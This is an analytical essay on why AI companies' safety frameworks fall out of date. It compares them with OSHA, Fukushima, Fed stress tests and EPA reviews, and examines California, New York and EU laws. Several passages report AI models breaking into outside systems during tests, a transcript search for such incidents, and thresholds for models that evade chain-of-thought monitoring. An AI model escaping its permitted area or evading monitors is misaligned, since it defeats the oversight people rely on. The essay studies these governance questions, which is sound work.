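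Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office, examined the 58 significant health and safety standards that OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010. The standards took more than seven years on average, ranging from 15 months to 19 years. The office attributed the delays to added procedures, changing priorities and the high standard of proof that OSHA must meet in court. OSHA issued about two of these standards a year, and at that rate, replacing the 212 tightened limits one at a time would take more than a century, even if OSHA did nothing else.

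Many of OSHA's limits remain in force even though the agency itself says they are outdated and don't protect workers adequately. In 2013 it began publishing tables that show its own limits beside stricter ones from California, a federal research institute and the hygienists' association, and it encouraged employers to follow the stricter values. The ossification thesis predicts this kind of substitute for a rule. Some employers follow the stricter values, but an inspector generally cannot fine a company for exceeding a limit that isn't law.

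All three conditions for full lock-in hold here. The limits do not reflect known risks, regulators still enforce them, and the legal requirements for changing them are a large part of why they remain. Industry opposition also contributed, but it succeeded because the court demanded separate proof for each chemical. A company defending one old limit can rely mostly on the difficulty of meeting that requirement.

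### The tsunami estimate at Fukushima

Procedure mattered much less at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. When the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) applied to build the plant in the 1960s, it assumed a maximum tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height a 1960 tsunami from Chile had reached at a nearby port. The main buildings stood about 10 metres above sea level and the seawater pumps about 4 metres.

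TEPCO did revise the estimate, to 5.7 metres in 2002 and 6.1 metres in 2009. It used a method from Japan's civil engineering society that relied on the historical record of tsunamis, which was detailed for only about 400 years. But in 2002 a government earthquake panel warned that a major tsunami earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench off the coast. In 2008 TEPCO's own engineers calculated that such an earthquake could cause a tsunami up to 15.7 metres high at Fukushima.

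The company's executives did not act on this number. They asked the engineering society to study the matter further, and TEPCO did not report the figure to the regulator until 7 March 2011. Four days later, a tsunami of 14 to 15 metres flooded the plant and disabled most of its emergency power. Three reactors melted down.

The executives may have honestly doubted the estimate, since it came from a hypothetical earthquake and experts disagreed about the panel's warning. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen for failing to prevent the accident, but in 2025 a higher court overturned the order because it did not consider the warning reliable enough to have required immediate action.

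Self-interest probably influenced what they were willing to believe. A seawall would have cost tens of billions of yen and taken years to build, and another large TEPCO plant had been shut since an earthquake in 2007. The Japanese parliament's investigation concluded in 2012 that TEPCO had resisted new safety regulations partly because they would interfere with running its plants and weaken its position in lawsuits. That October, TEPCO's reform team said the company had feared that new measures against severe accidents would alarm the public and strengthen its opponents.

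Regulatory procedure helped keep the old assumption in place, because until 2012 Japan's regulator had no clear legal power to make existing plants meet new standards. But TEPCO did not need an order to protect its generators from flooding. The owner of the Tokai plant, farther south, raised the wall around its seawater pumps after the local government published a new tsunami forecast. The work was almost finished in March 2011. One of the three pumps failed, but the other two kept working and the plant cooled down safely.

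TEPCO's situation was closer to an AI company's than OSHA's was, because TEPCO already had a better estimate and could have acted on its own authority. Asking for more research was an easy way to postpone the decision, and it would have looked responsible if the tsunami had come 30 years later.

### Bank tests that assumed falling interest rates

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, tests large banks by calculating how much capital they would have left after an imagined recession. In February 2022, when inflation was above 7%, its main scenario combined a deep recession with short-term interest rates close to zero. Over the following year, the Fed raised its benchmark interest rate from near zero to more than 4.5%. In February 2023, it published another scenario in which short-term rates fell back almost to zero.

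A month later, Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. At the end of 2022, it had about $15 billion in unrecorded losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, nearly as much as its equity. After the bank announced a loss on other bonds, customers withdrew $42 billion in a day.

The scenario can't have misled the Fed about Silicon Valley Bank, because the bank had not yet taken the stress test. A 2018 law loosened the requirements for mid-sized banks, and rules issued in 2019 required banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets to take the test every two years, after a transition period. Silicon Valley Bank passed $100 billion in 2021 and would have faced its first test in 2024. It roughly tripled in size in two years, faster than the timetable assumed.

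Even a scenario with rising interest rates might not have revealed the problem. Accounting rules let the bank record bonds it planned to hold to maturity at their original cost, and its capital ratios excluded changes in the market value of its other bonds. The tests also didn't measure whether depositors would rush to withdraw their money. The Fed would have had to test the bank earlier, with a different scenario and a different measure of loss, to reveal the danger.

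Still, the scenario had become outdated even though the Fed writes a new one every year. The Fed's staff knew how to model rising rates, which they had included in some of the milder scenarios in 2013 and 2014. But the main scenario followed the pattern of past recessions, in which rates usually fall, and the experience of 2008 made that pattern especially convincing. Each year the Fed updated the numbers without questioning the kind of crisis they described.

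Self-interest played a larger role inside Silicon Valley Bank. The Fed's review, published in April 2023, found that the bank had repeatedly exceeded its internal limits on interest-rate risk since 2017. In 2022 the bank responded by changing its model's assumptions about how long customers would leave their deposits, which lowered the measured risk. It also removed some of its protection against rising rates. A bank that controls its own risk test can appear to keep the test up to date while changing it to produce a more favorable result.

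In October 2025 the Fed proposed inviting public comment on each year's scenarios before using them. This would help banks and outsiders spot mistakes, but it would also let banks argue against any scenario that looked unfamiliar and expensive.

### Reputation in place of procedure

| Old assumption | What mainly kept it in place | Who could have changed it, and how fast |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical limits from 1968 | Procedure and the cost of proving each case, which industry used | OSHA, in years per substance |
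| Low tsunami at Fukushima | Belief and interest, including fear of admitting a problem | TEPCO, which could have begun flood protection in 2008 |
| Falling interest rates in stress tests | Belief based on past recessions | The Fed, at the next yearly scenario |
| No early test for Silicon Valley Bank | Procedure, in the form of a transition period | The Fed, by changing its rule |

An AI company whose board can amend its framework within weeks, as Anthropic's did four times in 2026, avoids almost all of OSHA's procedural problem. But the rules at TEPCO and the Fed fell out of date for reasons that don't depend on procedure, and those can affect an AI company just as easily. OpenAI, for example, held a mistaken belief when it underestimated its unmonitored prototype. AI companies also have a commercial interest in lenient thresholds that is at least as strong as TEPCO's interest in a low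 tsunami estimate.

Fear of reputational damage could still slow a company's revisions somewhat, as procedure slows an agency's. The agencies Potter studied moved more slowly when they expected hostile overseers, and Karnofsky describes a similar fear of public anger within AI companies. Anthropic's small revisions went through faster than its rewrite, much as minor corrections to federal rules are common while large changes to contested rules are slow. Companies also work around their formal texts, as agencies do. OpenAI announced new monitoring requirements in blog posts without changing its framework, much as OSHA published better limits that it couldn't enforce.

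But reputation and procedure obstruct different changes. A court can strike down a stricter rule as easily as a looser one, and the 1992 decision removed hundreds of protections at once. The public, however, mostly punishes companies for loosening their rules. If reputation were the main obstacle, companies could easily add new dangers to their frameworks but would struggle to drop old safeguards, so the frameworks would grow and the oldest commitments would last longest. Anthropic's firm promise on chemical and biological weapons fits this pattern. OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its framework doesn't, perhaps because few people outside the field noticed it.

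Fukushima suggests an exception. Tightening a rule can damage a company's reputation if it implies that a product already in use is unsafe, and lawyers for injured customers may quote the change in court. OpenAI faces lawsuits over ChatGPT, so it has a reason to be careful about how it describes any new threshold for harm to users. There is no evidence that this has delayed a revision. OpenAI was also open about its concerns over Astra, but it had not yet released that model to customers.

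Another advantage of procedural rules over reputational pressure is that they require an agency to give its reasons. The Park Service's explanations became almost five times as long once courts were reviewing them. A company worried about its reputation needs only an explanation that its audience will accept. Anthropic, for example, gave only a general reason for changing its threshold for novel weapons. Reputational pressure can therefore delay a justified revision while doing little to prevent an unjustified one.

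Company safety policies also seem much easier to change than government rules. OSHA's limits have lasted 55 years, whereas Anthropic gave up its best-known promise after 29 months. Even so, a delay that would be trivial for a chemical limit can matter in AI. During the year Karnofsky spent trying to change the policy, Anthropic went from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6.

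## What AI laws say about changing a framework

California and New York have passed laws that require the largest AI companies to publish a safety framework and follow it. The European Union requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, and offers a Code of Practice, built around a safety framework, as a simple way to comply. These laws could lock companies into old threat models, because a state can penalize a company for departing from its own framework even when the clause it departs from is outdated. They could also keep frameworks current, because companies must review them regularly and explain what they change.

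### From voluntary policy to legal duty

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, has the full text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that covers ten topics, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside testers and the risks of using its models internally. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill sets no specific standards for these topics. Each developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, and California can penalize it for not following them.

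New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the text, copies most of California's wording. But California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one, which leaves less room for vague promises.

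The AI Act is the binding law in Europe. The rules on frameworks are in the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. The Commission's guidance describes the Code as voluntary, so a company may show that it complies with the AI Act in another way.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (safety chapter of the Code) |
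|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties for new models from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Who must have a framework | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
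| Dangers named | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes by a model without human oversight; a model evading control | The same | CBRN weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; any other systemic risk the company identifies |
| Review | At least once a year | At least once a year | Every 12 months, or sooner if the framework may no longer be adequate |
| Duty when the text changes | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change | The same | Keep a changelog for every update and give the EU's AI Office the full text within five business days |
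| Penalty for breaking one's own framework | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation | No separate fine; the Commission can fine breaches of the AI Act |

### How much the penalties harden a framework

The American fines are small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company that California requires to have a framework, and only the state's attorney general can sue. As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act caps fines for these developers at 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $10 billion in revenue could owe up to $300 million. A public finding that a company broke its own safety rules might hurt it more than an American fine would.

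A company can also avoid the penalty by changing its framework. The state laws apply to the current version and don't prohibit weakening it or require a regulator to approve changes. They also require no stronger justification for loosening a framework than for tightening it. A company can publish its justification up to 30 days after the change, whereas Anthropic's 2024 policy required Anthropic to publish a new version before it took effect.

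The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that SB 53 doesn't define a "material modification", so companies make the first judgment about which changes need explaining. A new definition of catastrophe, like the one Anthropic left out of its changelog, might not seem material to the company that wrote it. The European Code avoids this problem by requiring companies to explain how and why they made each update. But the explanation goes to the AI Office, and the public gets only a summary of the framework, and only where one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

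California also backs up the justifications it requires by barring developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company that dropped a safeguard to save money but told the public that the threat had receded would be taking a legal risk. This could help outsiders tell whether a company changed its framework to correct an error or for convenience, which is hard to tell from voluntary changelogs.

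The laws are most likely to lock in small details. In 2024, Anthropic's testers replaced outdated tasks before anyone had formally revised the policy. If a company's legal framework named particular tests, replacing them before amending the text could count as a violation. Leaving the names of tests out of the framework avoids this problem but gives outsiders less to check. The Code has a better solution for security measures, listing specific ones but accepting alternatives that achieve the same objective.

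### Dangers and computing thresholds written into law

A company can rewrite its own threat model but not one set by statute. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do so by one of the routes in the table.

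These conditions exclude some harms that have since appeared. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, so the definition doesn't seem to cover the attacks Britain's cybersecurity agency described, in which people used AI agents as tools. Gradual harm to vulnerable chatbot users will rarely meet the single-incident condition.

On the other hand, a fixed legal definition protects against changes made for a company's convenience. The legal threshold for a catastrophe stayed at 50 people when Anthropic raised its own.

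By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. These definitions concern who has to comply. The review doesn't have to cover the definition of catastrophic risk, so the state has planned to re-examine its computing threshold but not its threat model. The legislature would have to pass a new law to change either one.

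New York gave more discretion to its regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services. From 2028 the office must publish a yearly report that can recommend updates to any part of the law. It can also write rules to implement the law and require companies to report more, though it has no express power to redefine catastrophic risk. In May 2026 the law's sponsor introduced another bill, also titled *An act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), which went to committee. It would require the office to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028 and to review them every year in light of new science, incidents and gaps in the rules. Companies would find it harder to weaken their frameworks, but the standards could become hard to change, since the office would have to use the state's formal rulemaking procedure.

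Computing thresholds can become outdated even if the dangers stay the same. Suppose better training methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, the rate Anthropic used to illustrate AI progress. An ability that required 10²⁶ operations when California passed its law would require 10²⁵ about two years later, so a company could build a model with that ability without crossing California's threshold. The revenue condition also exempts smaller companies from having a framework, although attackers already use cheap open models. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that such models might need further legislation.

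In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a law that would cover models strong enough to pose catastrophic risks, with revenue and spending thresholds to capture very large developers. This should age better than a computing threshold, but someone has to measure a model's abilities to know whether the law applies. The proposal would also write a new list of four risk categories into law.

The EU can change the AI Act's computing threshold faster than it can change the Code, because the Act lets the Commission adjust the threshold without new legislation. The AI Office plans to review the Code at least every two years, and the first version took about a year to write, with more than 1,400 participants and 40 workshops. A statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* recommended regular reviews that could be less thorough than the original drafting.

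### How the European Code makes room for new dangers

It matters less that the Code is slow to change, because companies must look for dangers beyond the four it names. They start from five broad types of risk, such as risks to public health and to fundamental rights. The Code's examples include public mental health, which is closer to the claims in the ChatGPT lawsuits than anything in California's definition. Companies must also do open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, so this would be new work for most of them.

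The Code also requires a company to reassess its framework before the next scheduled review if it has reasonable grounds to think the framework has become inadequate. One example is a serious incident or near miss, involving its own models or similar ones, that suggests its risks are unacceptable. The break-in at Hugging Face could therefore have required a reassessment at signatories that had no part in it. However, the company judges whether the condition applies, and TEPCO's response to its tsunami estimate shows that such judgments can go wrong.

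Three other requirements also work against lock-in:

- For each model, the company must tell the AI Office what foreseeable conditions would undermine its argument that the risks are acceptable. If one of them occurs, it must update its report.
- For each of the four named dangers, it must define at least one level of capability that its model has not reached. This restores part of the promise that Anthropic dropped in March 2025.
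- It must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level any of its models has reached, and explain its assumptions.

The four named dangers could still take up effort that would do more good elsewhere, since companies must assess all four even if their own research suggests that one is minor. The Code limits this extra work by letting companies reuse assessments that are still appropriate. A shared list could also lead companies to overlook the same threats. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template for a hypothetical developer, draws mainly on the Code, so even companies that write their own frameworks may start from the same list.

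### Whether the legal lists restore dropped risks

Anthropic and OpenAI each keep a framework for legal compliance separate from their voluntary one. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework and said the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary policy, even where it "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" legal requirements. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet the "baseline legal requirements" of California and the EU, and keeps the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks.

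| Risk | Voluntary frameworks | Legal frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | OpenAI removed persuasion in 2025 | OpenAI lists it but sets no risk levels |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | OpenAI moved them to research in 2025; Anthropic dropped them in 2026 | Both companies list them |
| Cyberattacks | OpenAI has thresholds; Anthropic removed its references in 2026 | Both companies list them |
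| Loss of control | OpenAI studies parts of it; Anthropic added sabotage in 2026 | Both companies list it |

The lists of risks in AI laws have brought back some categories that a company's own policy left out. GovAI noted that Anthropic's 2026 policy removed nuclear and radiological weapons and cyber operations without explanation. All of these appear in the description of its compliance framework that Anthropic published about two months earlier.

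OpenAI's document names harmful manipulation as a danger but publishes no measurable risk levels for it, although the Code requires them for all four named dangers. The document is a public summary, so the company may have given the AI Office more. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. That is reasonable for influence operations, which are easier to see in use than in a laboratory. The document describes the danger mainly as influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns, which leaves out a chatbot that worsens one user's delusions.

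Nuclear and radiological weapons have a similar status. OpenAI's higher levels for CBRN weapons refer only to biological and chemical threats. The company says it can't fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting and promises more research.

Coverage of loss of control has improved more. OpenAI now has three levels for it, and a model reaches the second if, among other abilities, it can reliably evade monitoring of its chain of thought. Its voluntary framework had treated models that undermine safeguards only as a subject for research. OpenAI still calls most of these levels exploratory, but outsiders can check test results against their definitions.

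SB 53 also lowered the scale of harm that OpenAI's documents address. OpenAI's legal framework counts incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage as severe harm, whereas its voluntary framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. The law also counts serious injuries towards the 50, but OpenAI's wording doesn't mention them.

### Promising less or revising more

If companies can be punished for breaking promises, they may make fewer of them. Some wording in OpenAI's legal framework fits this prediction, such as the statement that the company "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", which it could hardly violate. But Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" in most companies' frameworks before SB 53 took effect, when breaking a promise carried no legal penalty. They gave the 12 frameworks a median score of 18%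 against 65 criteria from established risk management, and the best, Anthropic's, scored 34%.

Less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but the law probably wasn't the reason. The promise was in the voluntary policy, and Karnofsky had begun pushing for the rewrite before California passed the law. Anthropic had argued in December that SB 53 would stop companies from quietly abandoning transparency practices such as publishing frameworks and test results. The law may do that, but it doesn't protect a promise to pause made in a different document.

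The separate documents are better evidence that companies limit what the law can enforce. SB 53 penalizes a company for breaking its "frontier AI framework", and OpenAI has designated the Frontier Governance Framework as that document. The penalty apparently doesn't cover the more ambitious promises in OpenAI's voluntary framework. This is uncertain because OpenAI says the two frameworks together describe its practices and refers readers to the voluntary one for details of how it approves releases. Stelling and colleagues observed that it was legally unclear what would count as a violation. The ban on misleading statements may also apply to companies' voluntary policies.

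Required reviews may instead lead to more revisions. OpenAI has promised to assess its legal framework at least every 12 months and to publish a changelog and justification within 30 days of a material update. Its legal department oversees the process and decides which updates are required after considering new capabilities, industry incidents and changes in the law. Material changes then go to two boards or board committees. Lawyers will probably notice a new legal requirement quickly, but they may be slower to notice an outdated threat model unless safety staff press the point.

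So far the frequent revisions have been voluntary. Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy five times in 2026, though California's SB 53 doesn't appear to require it to review that document. The law's yearly deadline didn't force OpenAI to finish rewriting its Preparedness Framework either, because the deadline applies to OpenAI's other framework.

Companies also want to keep the freedom to change their frameworks. When Anthropic announced that it intended to sign the Code, it argued for flexible rules and cited its May 2025 change to its security standard as an example of learning from experience. That change excluded more insiders from the threats the standard covers. A duty to justify changes would not have prevented the revision, since Anthropic had already published its reasons.

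The early evidence fits neither prediction well. The two companies each seem to be keeping a cautious legal text and a more ambitious voluntary one that they can change as they like. This lowers the risk that the law will lock them into old threat models, but the law also does less to hold them to their strongest promises. If the legal text becomes outdated, staff may have to keep reporting on old dangers while the company bases its decisions on the newer document.

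The evidence comes from two companies over a short period. California's law has been in force for 11 months, so the first yearly reviews are now coming due. The EU has been able to impose fines for four months, and New York's law hasn't started. During the same period, models improved rapidly and OpenAI's models broke into another company, so a change in a framework could have many causes. Repeating the study by Stelling and colleagues in 2027, with separate scores for each company's legal and voluntary documents, would be a better test. Finding that specific promises had moved from the legal documents to the voluntary ones would support the view that penalties make companies promise less.

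## Commitments designed to be revised

The Fed wrote a new stress-test scenario every year, but each one assumed that interest rates would fall. Frequent updates weren't enough because they didn't change the underlying assumption about what a crisis would look like. Planned adaptation tries to prevent this by specifying in a rule, from the start, how its authors will gather evidence about it and when they will revise it.

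### How governments have done it

*Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) surveys US health, safety and environmental programmes for examples of planned adaptation. To qualify, a programme had to revise its rules when relevant knowledge emerged and also take steps to produce that knowledge. Only five of the 32 candidates did both. The candidates were programmes that looked promising, so the share across all US rules is probably much lower. The survey shows that planned adaptation is possible and rare, but it does not show that planned adaptation makes people safer.

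Aviation has a well-established process for revising its safety rules and practices. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates US air accidents and recommends changes, and the Department of Transportation must respond within 90 days to each recommendation addressed to it. The board can't write rules. It also doesn't run airlines or air traffic control, so it has little reason to protect them. By its own count, regulators and companies adopt more than 80% of its recommendations.

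In *Adaptive Regulation* (2019), Lori Bennear and Jonathan Wiener distinguish automatic adaptation, in which a formula changes the rule when some measurement changes, from discretionary adaptation, in which officials review the evidence and decide. A formula is quick and hard to influence by lobbying, but it works only if it measures the right thing. For example, a framework could require replacing any test on which models score above 80%. That would have dealt with Anthropic's saturated virology questions, but it would never have added sabotage by AI to the list of risks, because revising a threat model takes discretion.

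The best-known American example is the Clean Air Act, which since 1977 has required the EPA to review its national standards for common pollutants every five years, with advice from a committee of seven independent scientists. The law fixes the aim of protecting public health with an adequate margin of safety, but lets the EPA revise the limits. In 2001 the Supreme Court confirmed that the agency may not consider cost when it sets them.

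The EPA has usually missed the deadline. It finished reviews of its standards for airborne particles in 1987, 1997, 2006, 2012 and 2020, about six to ten years apart. Its limit for lead stayed the same for 30 years. The EPA set that limit at 1.5 micrograms per cubic metre in 1978, and its staff had reassessed the science by 1990, but the agency proposed no change. In 2008, after an environmental group sued and a court ordered the EPA to finish a review, it cut the limit to 0.15, a tenth of the old level.

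Even so, the duty to review had an effect. The environmental group could sue because the law set a deadline. OSHA has no duty to review its 1968 chemical limits every five years, so nobody can sue it for failing to do so. The annual limit on fine particles fell from 15 micrograms in 1997 to 12 in 2012 and 9 in 2024.

The particle standard also shows what producing knowledge involves. When the EPA first regulated fine particles in 1997, industry groups attacked the two large studies behind the decision and demanded the underlying data. Congress paid for more research, and the Health Effects Institute, funded by both the EPA and carmakers, reanalysed the studies and largely confirmed their results in 2000. The next review could therefore draw on this work instead of repeating the argument over the same papers.

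A newer approach is for regulators to approve changes before they happen. Normally, the maker of a medical device needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) each time it wants to make a significant change, which suits a hip implant better than software that improves with new data. Since a law passed in December 2022, the maker has been able to submit a plan for future changes along with the device. Under FDA guidance from 2024, the plan should describe the changes, how the maker will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. For example, the maker of software that detects collapsed lungs on X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from more hospitals and release the new version only if it still finds at least 95% of cases. Once the FDA approved the plan, the maker could release that version without another application, but it would need one to use the software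 to look for tumours.

An AI company could use the same method to replace tests it expects to stop being useful. The method wouldn't work for new threats, because the plan has to describe the change in advance. The FDA's approach is also too recent to have much of a safety record.

### Objections to planned revision

One objection to revisable commitments is that people can't plan around rules that keep changing. Nielson's argument for delay in rulemaking rests on this point. The usual reply is that rules change anyway, and a schedule at least lets people know when. This is persuasive for modest revisions at known dates but less so for revisions after incidents, which can't be scheduled. A company can reduce the problem by keeping its aim fixed for several years and promising to keep each new safeguard for a minimum period unless it fails.

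Capture is a more serious danger. Every review gives interested parties another chance to weaken a rule, and they may try to influence the reviewers as well as the result. In 2018 the EPA's leaders dismissed an expert panel that had been advising the scientific committee on particle pollution. Many of the panel's members met on their own the following year and recommended a stricter limit, but the EPA kept the existing limit in 2020. A new administration then replaced the whole committee and reopened the decision, which led to the stricter limit of 2024. Each side accused the other of choosing advisers to get the result it wanted.

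Defenders of planned review can answer that interested parties also benefit when a rule never changes, as chemical companies did under OSHA. The dismissed panel could also embarrass the EPA because everyone knew a review was under way and what evidence it was supposed to consider. But inside an AI company, the people who gain from a weaker rule may also run the review, so the company has to deliberately separate the two roles.

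Reviews can also become routine. In *Reexamining Regulations* (2007), the Government Accountability Office looked at nine agencies that completed more than 1,300 reviews of existing rules between 2001 and 2006. Reviews required by law most often ended with no change, while voluntary reviews led to changes more often. Agencies probably chose to review rules they already wanted to change, so the comparison makes required reviews look less useful than they are. A review that ends with no change may also have confirmed that the rule was good.

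Still, the finding suggests that a review date alone produces paperwork rather than a real reassessment of the rule. One remedy is to require new evidence at each review, such as a fresh attempt to defeat the safeguard, and to have reviewers write down, before they see the evidence, what result would make them change the rule.

### Choices in writing the commitment

A scheduled review prevents neglect, because someone has to look at the rule even if nothing has gone wrong. But the review may run late, as it did at the EPA, and managers can use the schedule as an excuse to put off urgent questions until the next date. Courts eventually enforced the EPA's deadline, but no court will enforce a voluntary one. The company can instead set a consequence for missing the date, such as a rule that it may not test more capable models until it has finished the overdue review. The earlier model of revision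 intervals can help the company decide how often to hold reviews, given how fast the danger changes and how much a revision costs.

A review triggered by an incident can address problems that can't wait for a scheduled one. For example, after its models carried out break-ins during tests, Anthropic added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise that a model can't solve without leaving the permitted area. Its pre-release checks hadn't shown that the models would behave so badly, as Anthropic acknowledges in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

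People can disagree about whether an event should trigger a review. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes a list of complaints by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, one of which concerns a letter that Anthropic sent to Congress about these incidents and later walked back. In it, Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". If a commitment had required a review only after misaligned behaviour, this explanation would have meant that no review was required. A trigger should depend on what happened, such as a model reaching somebody else's computer, and the review should then establish the cause.

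People may also hide events that trigger unpleasant reviews. Pilots in the US can report near misses confidentially to NASA, and those who report an unintentional violation within ten days generally avoid a penalty. AI testers could have similar protection. But reviews triggered by events can still miss dangers that produce no event until it is too late, and a dramatic incident can draw staff away from working on those dangers.

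That is the reason for a standing search for threats that nobody has listed. It keeps staff from looking only for what is on a framework's list, but it has no natural end and can turn into a token exercise. The company's existing assumptions can also limit where staff look. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed its Claude models could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August 2026, while assembling material for METR, it came across another set of transcripts with internet access that it had missed. That set contained a fourth incident, from January.

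Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of testing and training. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, just under 2%, for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring about internet access, but a search for web addresses can't find a danger that leaves no such trace. A standing search should therefore include some people who work without a list of what to look for. They should have a fixed amount of time, and a senior person should be required to answer their findings in writing.

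Fixing a commitment's aim while letting its tests change prevents false reassurance from a test that is too easy. The air quality standards and the FDA's approach both work this way. The risk is that a company will replace a test because its model failed it. Running the old and new tests on the same model and publishing both results makes this harder to hide. If the model is dangerous by the old test and safe by the new one, the company has to explain the difference.

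A company can make its safeguards easy to tighten and hard to loosen, so that they survive a change of leadership. US law does this for appliance efficiency standards. In January 2001 the Department of Energy adopted a stricter standard for central air conditioners, and the next administration replaced it with a weaker one. In 2004 a federal appeals court restored the stricter standard because the law forbids the department from weakening a standard it has issued.

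This asymmetry lets old safeguards pile up, and it may also make a company hesitate to try a new safeguard that it can't easily remove. A trial period would still allow precautions like Anthropic's early protections for Claude Opus 4. For example, the company could remove a new safeguard under the ordinary procedure during the first six months, but would have to meet the higher standard after that.

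Expiry dates are meant to clear out old rules, but they also remove protection if nobody renews a rule that is still needed. The US programme for protecting about 3,200 high-risk chemical plants against terrorism depended on Congress renewing its authority. The House voted 409 to 1 to do so in July 2023, but one senator blocked the extension, and the authority lapsed on 28 July. Inspectors lost their power to enforce the rules, although the danger from the chemicals had not changed. An expiry date is safer on an exception than on a safeguard, because if nobody acts, the exception ends and full protection returns.

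Finally, someone other than the company's managers can approve changes, so that the person revising a rule is less tempted to weaken it than the people it restrains. An outsider may know too little, take too long or come to depend on the company for access and income. The company may also pick outsiders it expects to agree, as the dispute over the EPA's advisers illustrates. It helps to give the outsider a deadline and a narrow question, such as whether a proposed safeguard works as well as the current one. If the outsider misses the deadline, the current safeguard should stay, because otherwise managers would benefit from overloading the outsider.

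### Anthropic's Roadmaps and Risk Reports

Since February 2026, Anthropic has used two recurring documents to keep its safety policy up to date. The rules in this table come from the July 2026 version of the policy.

| | Frontier Safety Roadmap | Risk Report |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Goals for security, alignment, safeguards and public policy | Threat models, test results, safeguards, the level of risk, and whether the benefits justify it |
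| Timing | No fixed interval; updates on whether Anthropic has met its goals | Every three to six months |
| Approval | The policy names nobody | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| What the public sees | A redacted version | A redacted version that discloses each redaction |
| If practice falls short | The next Risk Report must discuss missed goals | A later report must discuss noteworthy departures from the safeguards described |

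The policy combines scheduled reviews with event-based ones. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has publicly analysed. It must do the same within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The 30 days begin when the company reaches that conclusion, so a slow assessment delays publication.

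Each Risk Report must state the criteria for choosing which threats to assess. This is useful because OpenAI and Google DeepMind applied different criteria to persuasion and reached opposite decisions. But the policy doesn't require anyone to search for threats outside those criteria. In the misalignment section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), the claim that the threat modelling is sufficient takes up about two of roughly 60 pages.

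The Roadmap's rule against loosening goals is mild. Anthropic will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious just because it couldn't meet it. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had met two goals by launching its planned "moonshot" research projects on security and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. These goals were easy to check, but launching a project and writing a report don't by themselves make a model safer. Anthropic replaced the launch goal with more detailed goals for the projects, which is how a revisable target should develop.

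Changes to the policy still need the board's approval, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can usually decide on their own that a Risk Report's evidence is good enough. They share the report and their decision with the board and the Trust afterwards. Calvin also complains that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and that its legal framework lacks binding provisions on internal use. Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility.

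The August report shows what regular disclosure can uncover. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It also revised its earlier assessment of known chemical and biological weapons after finding an eleven-month gap in its classifiers. The classifiers went live in May 2025, so a gap that long must still have been open in February, when the company missed it in its first Risk Report.

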